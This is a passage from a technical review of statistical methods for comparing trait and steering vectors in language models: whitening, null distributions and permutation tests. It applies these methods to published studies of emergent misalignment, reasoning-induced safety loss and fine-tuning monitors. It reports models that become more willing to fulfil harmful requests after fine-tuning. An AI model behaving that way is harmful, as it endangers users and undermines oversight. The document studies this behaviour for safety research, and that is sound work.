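| 1 | 1 |

With one sample per dimension, noise hides the direction that separates the two means. Only the direction they share remains detectable, so the whitened means lie on the same line. Boudjemaa and colleagues saw the same collapse in simulations with 5,000 samples and 500 dimensions when the noise was strong enough. Their correction adjusts the estimated variances and compensates for errors in the estimated directions. It recovers the correct angles in the limit, provided all the relevant directions are detectable.

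### Reasoning and safety directions in Qwen2.5

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses whitened cosines to explain why training on harmless reasoning problems can make a model less safe. After such training, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10 to 20 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13 to 25 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Models from two other families and a larger Qwen2.5 model did not show the same combination of worse safety and preserved reasoning.

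The safety direction is the mean activation for refusals minus the mean for compliant answers, over 520 harmful prompts. The reasoning direction is the mean for correct solutions minus the mean for the model's own wrong ones, averaged over four sets of problems. Zhu and colleagues estimated the covariance at each layer from the last token of 600 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and added a ridge of 0.001. The table gives the whitened cosine between the two directions at selected layers.

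| Layer | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 18 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| 23 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| 26 | −0.16 | −0.75 |
| Last (35 or 27) | −0.03 | −0.71 |

The cosine is negative from layer 10 onward in the smaller model and from layer 4 onward in the larger one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that improving reasoning moves activations away from safe behavior, and that whitening has removed the trivial correlations due to anisotropy.

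The second conclusion relies on variances estimated from only 600 samples, which is few for activations with 2,048 coordinates in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger one. The estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger. The ridge sets these variances to 0.001, which gives components in these directions a weight of 1,000, compared with about 1 where the variance is 1. If 1 percent of a vector's squared length lies in these directions and the other variances are around 1, that 1 percent contributes about ten times as much to the squared length after whitening as the other 99 percent.

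A random direction in the larger model would have 83 percent of its squared length in the unmeasured directions. The safety and reasoning directions are not random, but they come from the ends of complete answers, while the covariance comes from prompts alone, so there is little reason to expect them to lie within the directions in which the prompts varied. The reported values may therefore be close to raw cosines computed after deleting those 599 directions. Any uneven variance among the remaining directions would be left uncorrected.

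Six hundred samples are still enough to identify the directions with the highest variance. For data with equal variance in most directions, the theory that Boudjemaa and colleagues use implies that a direction stands out only if its variance is at least 2.8 times the background in the smaller model and 3.4 times in the larger one. But the variance estimates would be badly wrong. If every true variance were 1, the largest estimate would be about 8 in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. Zhu and colleagues note that the regularized matrix is numerically stable. This protects against rounding errors when the matrix is inverted, but not against errors in the estimates.

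The long run of layers with negative cosines adds less evidence than it seems to, because each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives, so neighboring layers are far from independent. The cosine also does not predict very well how training moves the activations. In the layers that Zhu and colleagues link to safety decisions, the cosine averages −0.13 in both models. Training moved the activations in these layers consistently away from safety in the larger model, by 7.08 on average. In the smaller model, the activations moved in different directions in different layers and the average shift was close to zero, although safety declined by a similar amount in both models.

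### Word associations before and after whitening

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) used a much larger reference sample in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares cosines between groups of words, for example to test whether names typical of one ethnic group are closer to pleasant words than names typical of another. Ono and colleagues applied ten such tests to seven language and embedding models with 100 to 768 dimensions. They estimated each covariance from up to 100,000 vocabulary items or sentences, with a ridge of 0.001.

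After whitening, 12 of the 70 results were no longer significant, 10 became significant, and the significance of the other 48 did not change. Eight of the 12 that lost significance concerned race. Some results also changed direction. In GPT-2, musical instruments initially appeared less pleasant than weapons, with an effect size of −0.87, but after whitening the effect size was 1.05.

Ono and colleagues also compared cosines with human judgments of similarity, because a change in a result doesn't show which version is right. Across three benchmarks and seven models, whitening significantly improved the agreement in 11 cases, worsened it in 5 and made no significant difference in 5. The improvement was greatest in GPT-2, where the average raw cosine between random vectors was 0.997. On one word benchmark, the rank correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human judgments rose from 0.26 to 0.62.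 For word2vec, whose average raw cosine was only 0.06, the same correlation fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66.

These gains may not carry over to trait vectors. Ono and colleagues whitened word vectors that still contained a common mean, and their procedure subtracts the mean before rescaling. They compared the result with the raw vectors, so part of the improvement, perhaps most of it in GPT-2, could come from the subtraction. Trait vectors no longer contain the common mean, so they could gain only from the rescaling.

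Whitening sometimes makes little difference. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (2026) used embeddings to trace how people move from one concept to the next when they list words, and whitening left the measurements nearly identical for two of its datasets.

Ono and colleagues did not test other reference texts or other values of the ridge. They recommend reporting whitened results alongside the raw ones, partly because an auditor could otherwise use whitening to hide a documented bias. The same precaution would be useful for trait vectors, since a researcher who can freely choose the covariance and the ridge can change the cosine considerably.

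### Noise in low-variance directions

Whitening gives more weight to directions in which activations hardly vary. These directions may contain little except noise, and there can be thousands of them, so a common objection is that whitening amplifies noise. Within each direction, however, it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

Sampling noise can greatly reduce the measured cosine between whitened trait vectors. With m independent responses in each of the two conditions, the noise in the difference of means has covariance 2S/m, where S is the within-condition covariance. Whitening turns this into 2I/m, so the noise adds 2d/m to the vector's squared length on average, where d is the vector's dimension. Suppose d is 3,584 and the true trait vector has a whitened length of 5. With 100 responses per condition, the signal contributes 25 to the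 squared length and the noise about 72. Two such traits with a true whitened cosine of 0.8 would then have a measured cosine of about 0.21, if their errors are independent. With 1,000 responses per condition, it would be about 0.62.

A drop in cosine similarity after whitening can mean that uneven variance had inflated the raw cosine, or simply that the whitened vectors are noisier. Comparing whitened vectors for the same trait from two halves of the data helps distinguish these explanations, as it does for raw vectors.

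### Coordinates the model does not use

Another objection to whitening is that the model never computes in whitened coordinates. Its layers operate on the unwhitened residual stream, and RMSNorm divides by the raw length, to which the high-variance directions contribute most. A shared component that whitening shrinks may be large in the activations the model processes.

But a large component need not have a large effect, as Sun and colleagues' test with averaged massive activations suggested. The model can apply small weights to a high-variance direction and large weights to one that barely varies, and neither the raw nor the whitened cosine accounts for these weights.

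The raw cosine compares how traits move activations in the model's own units, while the whitened cosine compares those movements relative to the normal variation in each direction. Adding each vector to the activations and comparing the changes in the model's next-word scores is a more informative test of whether malice and sycophancy affect what the model writes in the same way. This test should use the original vectors, because a whitened vector no longer represents the difference between the two conditions.

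## Random vectors and other null distributions

Centering and whitening change the cosines. A researcher can instead compare the original cosines with those expected if the traits had nothing relevant in common. The distribution of cosines under that assumption is the null distribution. A high cosine is evidence of a shared direction only if it is unusually large for this distribution.

A null distribution should preserve everything about the procedure except the property being tested. If the claim is that malice and sycophancy share a "bad" direction, the null vectors should use the same model, layer and baseline, and the same number of equally vivid responses, but represent concepts that have no badness in common. If the null vectors also lack the common baseline, a significant result could come from either the badness or the baseline.

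*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies this principle to similarity between models. It repeatedly shuffles which sample in one model corresponds to which in the other and recomputes the score each time. Shuffling destroys the correspondence but keeps the number of samples and dimensions, which can raise similarity scores on their own. The paper then rescales the original scores so that any score below the null's critical value becomes zero.

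### Isotropic random vectors

The simplest null uses isotropic vectors, which are equally likely to point in any direction. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution of the cosine ρ between two of them in d dimensions. Its density is proportional to

(1 − ρ²)^((d−3)/2)

In thousands of dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random vectors is almost normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.014 for activations with 5,120 coordinates. Zeng and colleagues count a cosine as above baseline if it exceeds two standard deviations, or 0.028 here. Because real activations have uneven variance, the cosine between almost any two vectors from a real model would exceed this threshold.

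Nadaf shows that the isotropic estimate of chance similarity can be far too low. He compared three models that other researchers had fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After he removed a component common to all three, the shifts in their activations had a similarity of 0.90. Under the isotropic null, the similarity expected by chance is 0.014. But random weight changes of matching size had a similarity of 0.11 in the same analysis, because removing a common component leaves correlated remainders. The observed 0.90 is far above both figures, but a result of 0.10 would have looked highly significant under the isotropic null even though random weight changes produce about the same similarity.

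### When lengths matter

Researchers often rescale random vectors to the length of the trait vector and call the control norm-matched. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so in a cosine test this rescaling doesn't change an isotropic null distribution.

Length matters when researchers compare steering effects, because a longer vector usually changes the output more. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested 109 steering settings across four models and seven behaviors, and compared each with 20 random vectors of the same length. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the random ones had almost no average effect.

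Vectors of equal length may not disturb the model equally, though. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, split steering vectors into two parts and found that one part, with 15.4 percent of the squared length, kept 96.3 percent of the effect they studied. Raj therefore added a control in which the random vectors changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about as much as the real vector did, using KL divergence to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. These vectors also had almost no average effect on the target behaviors.

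A steering vector can also outperform random vectors for the wrong reason. Gao and colleagues used questions with the options A, B and C to build vectors meant to move a model's judgment of a behavior, for example from "taboo" to "expected". They then reassigned the letters. In one arrangement, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length, the steering vectors still pushed the model 3.00 units toward the originally correct letter, but 0.33 units away from the correct meaning. Comparing them with random vectors could not show that they represented a letter, because the random vectors contained neither the letter nor the meaning.

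Lengths can also affect the null distribution of cosines if a researcher generates random condition means and then subtracts a common baseline from them. By the earlier formula for a shared baseline, the expected cosine between the differences is 0.5 when the random means are as long as the baseline and 0.1 when they are three times as long.

Matching the raw lengths would still be a mistake, because real condition means share a large common part. Suppose the trait means and the baseline all have length about 100, the trait means lie 3 units from their center, and the baseline lies 1 unit from that center. The formula gives unrelated traits an expected cosine of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, but random means of length 100 would give 0.5. Adding random vectors of length 3 to the center of the trait means would give the right value.

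### Stronger nulls and the shared offset

The table lists six null distributions, roughly from least to most realistic. The last column shows whether the null vectors contain the shared offset that a common baseline gives to trait vectors.

| Null | Recipe | Hypothesis it can test | Shared offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw every coordinate independently with equal variance | Trait vectors are no more similar than arbitrary directions | No |
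| Covariance-matched | Draw normal vectors with mean zero and the activations' covariance | Uneven variance explains the similarity | No |
| Real differences | Subtract the activation for one random text from that for another | As above, without assuming a normal distribution | No, if each difference uses new texts |
| Subspace | Draw random vectors within the top k principal components | The similarity comes from having only k dimensions available | No |
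| Sign-flipped | Reverse each trait–baseline pair with probability ½, then average | The trait and baseline sides don't differ consistently | Yes, but with a random sign |
| Construction-matched | Run unrelated concepts through the whole procedure | The traits are no more similar than other concepts treated the same way | Yes |

Covariance-matched random vectors need a mean of zero, because the model's average activation cancels out when real trait vectors are computed. The cosine similarity between two such random vectors then has a standard deviation of about one divided by the square root of the participation ratio.

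Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested how much these refinements matter for a model's predictions. They moved the residual stream of a small GPT-2 at layer 6 along several kinds of direction, using about 2 million tokens of web text. Moving it along the difference between two covariance-matched random activations changed the predictions more than moving it equally far in an isotropic random direction. Differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as the covariance-matched ones, so assuming a normal distribution mattered little here.

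They also found a flaw in an earlier experiment by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel. That experiment had moved each activation toward another one, along

d = x_target − x_base

where x_base is the activation being changed. Moving along d adds some of the target but also removes some of the original, and removing what the model has already computed is especially disruptive. The earlier experiment had found that real targets changed the predictions more than random ones. This difference nearly disappeared when Lee and Heimersheim used differences between two activations that did not include the original.

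Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Replacing activations with these approximations had disrupted GPT-2 far more than isotropic errors of the same size, which had looked like a peculiarity of the autoencoders. The new baseline showed that uneven variance in the activations explained much of the difference. At layer 6, covariance-matched errors were about as disruptive as the approximations, although the match varied between layers.

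If the trait vectors all subtract a shared baseline, the null differences should share one too, averaged over as many texts as the real baseline. If each trait instead has its own matched neutral text, the null differences should not share a baseline. Differences that all subtract the same text have cosines of about 0.5 with one another, which would be far too high for such traits.

The subspace null depends heavily on k, the number of components chosen, because its cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√k. This is 0.35 for eight components and 0.1 for 100. The subspace null weights the chosen components equally and ignores the rest, so it describes uneven variance more crudely than the covariance-matched null does.

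Sign-flipping, also called label shuffling, builds a null distribution from the real data. For a pair of traits, the researcher shuffles the labels separately for each trait, rebuilds both vectors and computes their cosine. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) uses a test of this kind to compare the direction of an emotional quality in two languages' word embeddings. It also describes a second test that pools the words from both languages and shuffles the language labels. Both directions then come from random halves of the same pool, so the null cosine is near 1. For traits, a researcher could pool malicious and sycophantic responses and shuffle the trait labels. This would test whether the two vectors differ, but not whether they share anything, because the shuffled vectors would still contain whatever the two traits have in common.

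Each shuffle has to repeat every step that used the labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) sorts 75 social roles into five levels, from micro to macro, and builds a direction by contrasting the two ends. Shuffling the labels while keeping this direction fixed gives strong evidence that the roles fall in the expected order. The evidence is weaker when the direction is rebuilt after each shuffle, because the real direction fits well partly due to the choice of roles at its ends.

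Of these nulls, only the construction-matched one reproduces the consistently positive cosines that a shared baseline creates. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, for example, the vectors for six unrelated concepts had a mean cosine of 0.53 when they shared a pool of neutral sentences. The cosines between seven vice vectors could therefore easily exceed the first five nulls and still be no higher than those between the vectors for those six concepts.

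### SteerCheck

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how closely three kinds of null vector resemble a real steering vector, and how this affects the comparison. They computed the real vector, which has 5,120 coordinates, by averaging the difference in activations at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B over 128 pairs of answers, one less sycophantic than the other. They then drew 320 null vectors of each kind: isotropic, within the top eight principal components, and sign-flipped.

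They matched the vectors by their effect on outputs rather than by length. For each vector v, they chose a scale c at which it changed predictions on neutral prompts by a KL divergence of about 0.1. For small changes, this divergence is approximately

½ c² vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv. A length-matched random vector may therefore appear ineffective simply because the model hardly responds to it.

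The real vector moved the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on average, in the intended direction.

| Null vectors | Standard deviation of cosine with real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of average effect | Draws that match or exceed the real vector | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Top eight components | 0.34 | 8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
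| Sign-flipped | 0.58 | 25% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

Luo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, and the average effect met it against the isotropic and subspace vectors but not against the sign-flipped ones. The effect would have met the more common threshold of 0.05 in all three comparisons.

They also required the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects to exceed the corresponding values for the null vectors. It was −1.50, so the vector had an effect in the wrong direction on at least seven questions. It failed this requirement against all three kinds of null, and therefore failed the test overall. Luo and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that the vector has no specific effect, because they don't know how large an effect must be for the second requirement to detect it. The full test can be passed, since vectors for switching from English to French passed it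 in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but those results did not hold up under a check that allowed for slight violations of the test's assumptions.

The standard deviation for the subspace vectors is 0.34. It would be 1/√8, or 0.354, if the real vector lay entirely within the top eight components, so the measured value implies that roughly nine tenths of the real vector's squared length is in those eight directions out of 5,120. A vector like this can have a large cosine with an unrelated one much more easily than the isotropic null suggests.

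Vectors with cosines of about 0.30 to the real one had 73 percent of its effect, and those with cosines of about 0.49 had 85 percent. Even the isotropic vectors averaged 26 percent. If these figures hold for other traits, steering with a malice vector could noticeably increase sycophancy even though the two vectors have only a moderate cosine. But the figures come from one behavior at one layer, and the three kinds of vector tested differ in more than their cosines.

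### Why sign-flipped vectors keep the original direction

Randomly reversing half of the pairs makes their common component much shorter, but that component can still be large relative to the components that differ between pairs, because averaging shortens those about as much.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each pair's difference has a component of 3 in a common direction and a component of 4 in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

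1. Without any flips, the average has a component of 3 in the common direction. The individual components combine to a length of 4/√100 = 0.4, so the average points almost exactly in the common direction.

2. If 45 pairs flip and 55 do not, which is a typical imbalance, the common component shrinks to 3 × (55 − 45)/100 = 0.3.

3. The individual components still combine to a length of 0.4, because reversing perpendicular vectors doesn't change the length of their sum.

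4. The flipped average therefore has length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 with the common direction. If 55 pairs had flipped instead, the cosine would be −0.6.

With 10,000 pairs, both components would be a tenth as large and the cosine would be the same. More data therefore does not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues derive a general approximation for the standard deviation of this cosine. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the direction of the average difference, with length 1, it is

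A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is high when the individual pairs agree closely with their average. For the sycophancy vector it was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across three datasets and seven layers each, in two Qwen models, simulated standard deviations ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

This is awkward for comparisons between traits, because the null becomes wider as the traits become more similar. For example, suppose the malice and sycophancy vectors have a cosine of 0.8, and each flipped vector has a cosine of 0.6 or −0.6 with its original. If their other components are unrelated, the two flipped vectors have a cosine of about 0.29 or −0.29.

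If A is close to 1, each flipped vector is nearly the same as the original or its opposite. A single pair of traits would then match its real cosine in about half of all shuffles, so p could hardly fall below 0.5 however similar the traits were. With seven traits, all seven signs would agree in 1 shuffle out of 64, so p could hardly fall below about 0.016.

Reversing exactly half of the pairs would remove the common component in the example. Luo and colleagues used a version of this for their French and English vectors, with eight positive and eight negative signs in each block of 16 pairs. But the real labels have no reversals, so they are not one of the balanced arrangements, and the usual argument that a shuffling test is exact no longer applies.

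Sign-flipping also cannot separate a trait from anything that always accompanies it. In the sycophancy data, the less sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the more sycophantic one with "Yes". Each flip reversed both differences, so even a clear pass would not have shown which of the two the vector represents.

### Nulls that resemble the target

The four sign-flipped vectors that beat the real one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were effective because they were nearly the same vector. Luo and colleagues argue that this does not invalidate the p-value, which depends on whether both orientations of a pair were equally likely under the null hypothesis. However, the test is demanding because a vector must outperform close copies of itself, and one that fails may still have a specific effect.

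Rudeness, greed and cowardice would make a poor null for testing whether undesirable traits share a "bad" direction, because their vectors would contain that direction too. The direction could therefore exist even if malice and sycophancy were no more similar to each other than these traits are. If malice and sycophancy were clearly more similar, that would support the narrower claim that they share something ordinary vices lack.

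Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines between the null vectors and the real one. But with a shared baseline, the offset would make these cosines high for any concept. Human ratings of how undesirable each comparison concept is would be more useful.

They also recommend finding out what a test can detect before interpreting a negative result. They did this by constructing vectors with known alignment to the direction that most affects the behavior. For trait similarity, a researcher could add the same small vector to seven unrelated concept vectors and lengthen it until the test detects it.

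### A worked test for seven traits

Suppose a researcher has built vectors for seven vices against the same baseline and wants to know whether they are more similar to each other than vectors built the same way for any seven traits would be. The researcher adds 21 comparison traits that are just as vivid but morally neutral, such as shyness, nostalgia, pedantry and an obsession with trains.

1. Build all 28 vectors in the same way, with the same prompt template, number of responses, filter and layer, and with exactly the same baseline responses.

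2. Compute the 21 cosines among the seven vices and take their mean.

3. Choose seven of the 28 vectors at random and compute the mean of their 21 cosines. Repeat this 9,999 times. There are 1,184,040 possible sets, so repeats are rare.

4. If b random sets have a mean at least as high as the vices, the p-value is (1 + b)/(9,999 + 1).

If 80 random sets match or exceed the vices, p is 0.0081. The added 1 counts the real set as a possible set, so p cannot be zero. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses the same formula with 100 repetitions, so its p-values cannot fall below 1/101. Luo and colleagues ran into this limit because their first 100 draws were too few to pass a threshold of 0.01 with three comparisons.

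The test assumes that the vices would be interchangeable with the comparison traits if they had no extra similarity. This assumption would be false if, for example, the vices needed more extreme prompts or produced noisier vectors.

The 21 cosines come from only seven vectors, so they are not 21 independent pieces of evidence. If malice has a cosine of 0.9 with both cruelty and sycophancy, the cosine between cruelty and sycophancy must be at least 0.62. Cai and colleagues note that if the vectors are isotropic, any two of their cosines are independent, even if they share a vector, although the full set is not. Because of this pairwise independence, the standard deviation of the mean is that of a single cosine divided by √21.

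A shared offset changes this. A trait whose vector consists mostly of the offset tends to have high cosines with all the others, and a trait with a noisy vector tends to have low ones. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single cosine and ρ the correlation between two cosines that have a trait in common. Each cosine has a trait in common with 10 of the other 20. If the traits are independent draws from some larger population, the standard deviation of the mean is

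σ √((1 + 10ρ) / 21)

The correlation ρ cannot exceed 0.5 in this setting. At that limit, the 21 cosines are worth only 3.5 independent ones.

Suppose the cosines among unrelated traits average 0.50, with σ = 0.12 and ρ = 0.27, and the seven vices have a mean cosine of 0.62. The table shows how unusual that mean would be under different assumptions.

| Null | Expected mean | Standard deviation of mean | Distance of 0.62 from expected mean |
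|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, 5,120 coordinates | 0 | 0.003 | 203 standard deviations |
| Unrelated traits, cosines treated as independent | 0.50 | 0.026 | 4.6 standard deviations |
| Unrelated traits, with dependence | 0.50 | 0.050 | 2.4 standard deviations |

Drawing whole sets of seven vectors accounts for the dependence without requiring an estimate of ρ. It also shows that a "bad" direction that raised the mean cosine from 0.50 to 0.55 would probably go unnoticed with only seven traits.

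Raj handled the same kind of dependence with a different permutation. He tested whether the cosine between two of his seven behaviors predicts how much steering one changes the other. He shuffled the behavior names in all 5,040 possible ways and applied each shuffle to every model and layer at once. The real arrangement gave the strongest relationship of all, so p was 1/5,040, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. Shuffling names would not work for the vices, because it does not change the mean of their 21 cosines. However, using the same random sets at every layer would let the researcher combine layers without treating them as independent.

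The mean can also hide the effect of one unusual trait, since each trait appears in 6 of the 21 pairs. Repeating the test seven times, each time leaving out a different vice and using random sets of six, would show whether the result depends on a single vice. To claim that one pair is unusually close, the researcher should compare the highest of the 21 cosines with the highest cosine in each random set of seven, because the highest of 21 is likely to be large even if the traits are unrelated.

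## How published claims of convergence fare under these checks

The objection that high cosines between trait vectors are an artifact rests on three premises:

1. The vectors share a baseline, or at least a procedure that treats every trait or model in the same way.

2. This gives all the vectors a common component that is large enough to explain their cosines.

3. The study's null distribution, if it has one, lacks that component.

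If all of these premises hold, the cosines are not evidence that the traits share a direction, though the traits might still share one. Published studies use quite different baselines, so the premises hold for some studies and fail for others.

### Fine-tuned models measured from a common starting point

The best-known cosines come from research on emergent misalignment, which compares the same kind of misbehavior across several models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models fine-tuned on different harmful data. According to Nadaf, the cosines between these directions are above 0.8 in all but four layers.

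Nadaf describes each direction as a contrast between a fine-tuned model and the model it started from, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a difference of means over the fine-tuned model's own activations. The baseline matters because a comparison with the original model includes the general effects of fine-tuning, which cancel out when comparing two sets of answers from the same fine-tuned model.

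According to Nadaf, the directions share a baseline. All the models are fine-tuned versions of one released model, and he points out that the converging directions are updates to that common starting point. General drift alone could produce cosines of 0.8 if it made up 80 percent of each direction's squared length.

Drift may be that strong in some models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets and measured how far the average activation moved along seven trait vectors. In the Llama and Gemma models, these seven-number profiles had cosines of about 0.98 with a single axis for nearly every dataset, whether or not the model had become misaligned. Training on grade-school math moved these models in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. In the Mistral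 and Qwen models, the profiles from harmless training were less closely aligned with the axis. Seven numbers leave out most of what can differ between activations with thousands of coordinates, so 0.98 probably overstates how similar the full shifts were.

The common axis was also a poor measure of danger. Two Llama models had moved about equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4 percent of the time and the other 29 percent. A monitor that used only the distance along this axis missed 19 percent of the dangerous checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), while one that used only the honesty vector missed 3 percent. Much of what fine-tuned models have in common therefore seems to have little to do with misalignment.

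None of this establishes that drift explains the cosines above 0.8. In the propensity study by Hunter and colleagues, some pairs of fine-tuned models had cosines as low as 0.09, so a common starting point doesn't guarantee high similarity.

Neither Nadaf nor Li and colleagues mention a null distribution for the cosines above 0.8. Nadaf does comment on an untested null, but for a different cosine in the same paper, the 0.04 between the misalignment direction and the vector that a minimal adapter (a small set of added weights) writes into the residual stream. For isotropic vectors with 5,120 coordinates, 0.04 is 2.9 standard deviations above zero, so he regards "near-orthogonal" as a description and not a test result. Under a more realistic null, a cosine of 0.04 could be typical.

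Nadaf's own comparison of three such models comes closer to an adequate test. He found a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random weight changes, and it stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 in all 24 layers he measured. But random weight changes involve no training, so they lack the drift that training on any kind of advice might cause. Nadaf removed a common component before measuring similarity. If his similarity index behaves like an average cosine, that component can't have been the average of the three shifts, because removing the average would have forced the result to about −0.5. Some general drift may therefore still contribute to the 0.90.

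Models fine-tuned on good medical, financial and sports advice would make a better null. Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests how much this control could matter. He trained one model on a harmful mixture of four subjects and another on a harmless mixture, and measured how much training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The increase was 128.2 nats (the natural unit of log-probability) for the harmful mixture and 115.2, about 90 percent as much, for the harmless one. Yet 26.9 percent of the first model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0 percent of the second's, so the part of a shift specific to harmful data can be small and still matter a great deal.

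### Harmful and harmless answers from the same model

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, used a baseline that cancels general drift. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model the same 350 questions. A judge model scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Each model's harm direction is the mean activation for its answers that scored at least 3, minus the mean for its lower-scoring answers.

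Averaged over layers, the harm directions of the models trained on medical, financial and sports advice have cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with each other. Weckauff and colleagues grouped these three models because they consistently picked the description of a misaligned AI system as the one they resembled. The models trained on legal advice, security advice and insecure code picked the description of an aligned system, although they also gave many harmful answers. The harm directions don't follow this division, since the medical model's direction has cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models, which have a cosine of 0.81 with each other.

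High cosines can therefore arise without a shared baseline mean, but they could still come from the shared questions. Suppose a model gives harmful answers mainly to questions about gender and harmless ones mainly to questions about money. Its harm direction will then point partly from money to gender, and so will that of any other model that misbehaves on the same questions. This concern is realistic because Nadaf found that one fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others.

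Weckauff and colleagues report no null distribution, and the same problem affects their finding that classifiers for harmful answers transfer between all the models. A classifier could partly learn which questions tend to produce harmful answers. The researchers could probably remove this influence by comparing harmful and harmless answers to the same question, since they generated ten answers to each question for a different measurement.

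They also built a self-assessment direction for each model by subtracting answers that described the model as aligned from answers that described it as misaligned. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every model, which is evidence against a single "bad" direction that covers both harmful conduct and a bad self-description.

Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation in the legal and security models. The cosine between the two models' harm directions is 0.81, and the cosine between their self-assessment directions is 0.89. If the errors are independent, vectors this consistent would preserve at least 72 percent of any true cosine between harm and self-assessment. The answer format is a more serious problem. Some of the self-assessments were ratings or choices between two labels, so the self-assessment direction may partly represent which number or label the model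 wrote.

### Directions from code-trained models

Li and colleagues tested whether misalignment directions remain similar when the training data differ in format. They extracted directions from 32-billion-parameter Olmo and Qwen models trained on bad advice, insecure code or unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as code without changing the content, so that a question about blood donation became a function to complete.

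| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and medical advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
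| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The low cosines provide an accidental control for the procedure. Suppose the procedure gives every direction a common component with a share s of its squared length, and the remainders of two directions have a cosine of r. The directions then have a cosine of

s + (1 − s)r

Because r can't be lower than −1, s can be at most (1 + cos)/2. The cosine between medical advice and insecure code is −0.04, so s is at most 0.48, and it reaches that value only if the remainders are exact opposites. If the remainders are unrelated, s is about zero. So a component that the procedure adds equally to every model can't explain the cosine of 0.77 between medical and financial advice.

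A component that only the advice-trained models share could still explain the high cosines between their directions. The medical advice direction has a much higher cosine with the aesthetic preferences direction than with the direction from the same advice rewritten as code, so format strongly affects the cosine. Models trained on code may also write some of their misaligned answers as code, and then their directions would partly separate code from prose.

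Noise may account for some of the low cosines. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average, which may have left fewer such answers for estimating the directions. The cosine of −0.12 is negative in every layer, but neighboring layers are not independent, and unrelated vectors can easily have a cosine of that size when variance is uneven. Li and colleagues show convincingly that the directions are not always similar. Showing that they are unrelated or opposed would also require checking how well directions estimated from two halves of the same model's answers agree.

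### Signs of the cosines among seven traits

Convergence claims are usually about different traits in the same model. Nadaf reports that the negative traits in *Persona Vectors* move together, but this describes how the traits change, not the angles between their vectors.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* gives more direct evidence because it reports the cosines between the vectors for seven traits in four models before fine-tuning. The baseline for each trait is its opposite pole. The researchers wrote five system prompts for each pole, combined each prompt with 30 questions, and took the activation at the last token of the input. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so the vectors represent how it processes an instruction rather than how it behaves.

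The good traits are honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility, and the bad ones are sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. A shared offset raises all the cosines between them by the same amount, while a component that points one way for good traits and the other way for bad ones raises the cosines within each group and lowers those between the groups. If the offset has a share o of each vector's squared length and the opposed component has a share e, the expected cosines are

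within a group: o + e

between groups: o − e

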